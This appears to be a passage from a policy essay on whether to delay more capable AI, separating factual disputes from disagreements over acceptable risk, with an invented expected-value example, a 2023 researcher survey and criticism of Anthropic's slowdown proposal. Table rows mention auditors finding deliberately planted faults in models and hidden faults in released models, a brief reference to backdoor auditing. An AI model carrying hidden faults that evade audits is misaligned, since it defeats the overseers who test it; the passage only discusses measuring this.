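| When will a scan find most serious faults? | Facts | The share of varied planted faults that auditors find, measured every year |
| Does AI speed up interpretability as much as capability? | Facts | The same measure of speed-up for both |
| Would rivals keep to an agreed slowdown? | Facts, though hard to test | Outside evaluators inside companies in each country |
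| Does short-term work reduce basic research? | Facts | A count of researchers and computing by type of project over several years |
| How likely may a hidden fault be in a model that a company releases? | Acceptable risk | A public decision |
| How long may people wait for new medicines in return for more safety? | Acceptable risk | A public decision |

An invented example shows how the two kinds of disagreement combine. Suppose powerful AI would save a million lives a year, so a two-year delay would lead to two million deaths that it could have prevented. Suppose also that the worst kind of accident would kill a billion people. On average, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of that accident by more than 0.2 percentage points.

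Two people with identical values may disagree about a delay because they estimate the danger differently. If one of them puts the danger at 10% and thinks the delay would remove a tenth of it, that person should support the delay, because it lowers the danger by one percentage point. If the other puts the danger at 0.1%, that person should oppose the delay, since even removing the danger entirely wouldn't make up for the lives lost to the delay.

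Their estimates could easily differ that much. Henry cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Critics said the questions encouraged alarming answers. Henry thinks the odds should affect how much society spends on understanding AI, but not whether it tries to. This is convincing for research, which is useful at almost any level of danger, but not for delaying capability, which gives up a great deal if the danger turns out to be small.

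People who agree on every estimate of risk and benefit can still disagree about whether to delay more capable AI, and experiments on a model's activations cannot settle that disagreement. A patient who will die within two years would lose any chance of being saved by more capable AI, while a healthy person might gain a little safety from the delay. Some people also consider extinction far worse than the deaths it would involve, because it would prevent all later generations from existing.

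AI companies know the facts best, but this gives them no special authority over how much risk other people should bear. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to trusting the industry to police itself. He points out that when Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a slowdown, the company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown could help the leading company stay ahead. Amodei's November proposals ask for legislation, so he and Karpf agree that companies shouldn't decide alone, but Anthropic would still have helped write the first draft of the rules it has to follow.
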